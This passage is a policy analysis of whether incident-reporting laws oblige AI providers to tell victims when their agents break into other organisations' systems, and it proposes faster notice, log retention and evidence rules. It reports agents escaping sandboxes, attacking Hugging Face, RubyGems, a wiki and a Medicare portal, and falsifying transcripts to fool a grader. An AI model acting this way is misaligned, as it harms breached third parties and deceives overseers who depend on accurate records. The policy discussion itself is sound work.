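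After the story appeared, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### Testing the rules on a provider's own run

If a provider's agent breaks into another company's systems, none of the main reporting laws clearly requires the provider to tell that company. In the table, "breach" means a breach of the hacked company's own data, and the fines are maximums.

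| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Must the provider tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
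| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California's data breach law | A breach of unencrypted personal information | 30 days | Affected Californians, and the attorney general in larger cases | Damages to injured customers | No |
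| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data | 72 hours for the regulator | The regulator, and people at high risk | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | No |

SB 53 was written with internal runs in mind, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. But the definition of an incident in California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The law counts intangible property, so Marlow's data could count toward that total, but it would hardly reach it.

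The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category provides the best argument for calling the July attack reportable, because agents took over internal systems and falsified small parts of transcripts. OpenAI could answer that the agents falsified the transcripts to test a way of fooling a grader, and that exploiting a flaw to get past a control isn't deception. It could also dispute the link to a catastrophe.

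SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only if they are designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking skills, yet KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Legislators chose the high threshold. Their amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois will shorten the deadline in 2027, but Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the shared definition.

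Victims might not learn of an incident even when the provider must report it. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, but a provider that files its report on time has complied with the law even if it never contacts the company it hacked.

### Two reports to Brussels and one omission

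The EU's definition is broader. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including serious harm to property and the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an agent takes over servers and forces their owner to rebuild them, that might count as serious harm to property. Copying strangers' personal records might infringe the obligations that protect fundamental rights.

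Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, and note that the European Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding.

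A voluntary code of practice adds firmer deadlines for companies that sign it, as OpenAI has. The deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and that category would fit the Hugging Face incident fairly well. But Constantin points out that the deadlines don't cover an event like the takeover of the German wiki, where the agents mostly posted messages.

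The reporting duty also depends on which model was running, because it applies to providers of models on the EU market. OpenAI might argue that only the few agents that attacked Hugging Face using GPT-5.6 Sol could trigger a report, not the many that used its internal research model.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It also sent the Commission a report on the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems. This is an odd choice if OpenAI meant to report the more serious incidents, because agents at RubyGems tried to exploit a flaw that could have exposed users' access keys.

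The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The answers may show who started a run, but the AI Act doesn't require the office to pass them to a victim.

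### Why breach notices don't help

Data breach laws require whoever holds the data to notify people, so the duty falls on the victim of an attack, not the intruder. If Orrin's agent copies Marlow's customer records, Marlow may have to warn its customers, but Orrin has no corresponding duty to warn Marlow.

The deadlines also start only when the hacked company learns of the breach, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't noticed theirs. If Orrin says nothing, Marlow's customers may not hear about the breach, even though Marlow is following the law. These laws protect personal information, and investigators don't believe the agent reached any at the Medicare portal. If an agent reads only source code or unpublished statistics, there might be no duty to tell anyone.

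Negligence law could fill some of the gap. American courts generally expect someone who has created a continuing danger, even without fault, to take reasonable care to prevent further harm. If Orrin's logs contain Marlow's working passwords, Marlow could argue that Orrin should have warned it to change them. But courts developed that duty mainly for physical harm, so Marlow would again have trouble recovering purely financial losses.

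### Faster notice and longer records

A better rule could require the provider to warn the victim before finishing its full investigation. Within 72 hours of finding good evidence of a break-in, the provider would tell the victim which system the agent had entered, when, and what it seemed to have taken, with the details to follow. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by two weeks if it had applied to break-ins and required notice to the victim.

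The main objection is that early notices will often be wrong. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of agent runs, and a search that large is bound to produce false alarms. Requiring good evidence, such as a transcript in which the agent reads private files, would remove many of them. A warning about an unrepaired flaw could also leak, so the first notice should go privately to the victim and the national cyber agency. The Australian delay suggests that a notice shouldn't count until a person has acknowledged receiving it.

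The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. If the deadline starts only once the company has confirmed a break-in, the company has an incentive not to look for one. A legislature could start the deadline when staff first have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and require providers to search their tests regularly for break-ins.

Such searches need records. If OpenAI had deleted network logs after 90 days, it would have lost the logs of the Medicare breach on 17 September, five days before Services Australia first asked about the breach. American law already requires companies to preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a company that hasn't noticed a break-in has no reason to expect one. It would help if providers kept logs and job records of their own runs for at least a year, and stopped deleting them as soon as anyone suspected an intrusion.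 The main cost would be storage.

Employees could also report an incident that their employer won't. SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53 itself or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but an ordinary break-in may not count as either. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to the government about other suspected crimes. Neither law protects an Orrin engineer who tells only Marlow.

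Outside investigators would be more useful if they didn't need the provider's consent. A public investigator with power to demand records could ask who had approved the Hugging Face test, a question outside the scope that OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues. Australia has a Cyber Incident Review Board that examines serious incidents without assigning blame and can compel documents, though it might struggle to enforce a demand for records held in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies promised controls and audits in the accord they signed with the White House in September, but an audit checks a company's precautions rather than investigating a particular attack.

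### Admissions and the victims' need to know

Companies will resist these duties if every warning becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to reassure them by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps with the tone of a report, but it doesn't stop a claimant from relying on the facts in it.

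A 2022 American law on attacks against critical infrastructure goes further. It keeps a hacked company's mandatory incident report out of evidence but still lets the other side in a lawsuit obtain the company's existing records. Applying this rule to providers would, on balance, help victims. Marlow couldn't show a jury Orrin's warning, but it would know whom to sue and could demand the logs and transcripts, which are better evidence. In the meantime, it could also change its passwords and warn its customers.

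Complete immunity would be much harder to justify, because it would leave Marlow with the losses in return for Orrin's honesty, and a careless provider could avoid liability by sending a prompt email. Confidential reports to a regulator are also a poor compromise, because they protect the provider's reputation while the uninformed victim keeps using stolen passwords. The protection should therefore cover only the notice itself, and a provider that waits a month to send it without good reason should lose that protection.

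Penalties would still have to be high enough that a provider expects to lose more by staying silent than by reporting. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, Orrin would save money by admitting the $4 million attack only if outsiders had more than an 80% chance of tracing it.
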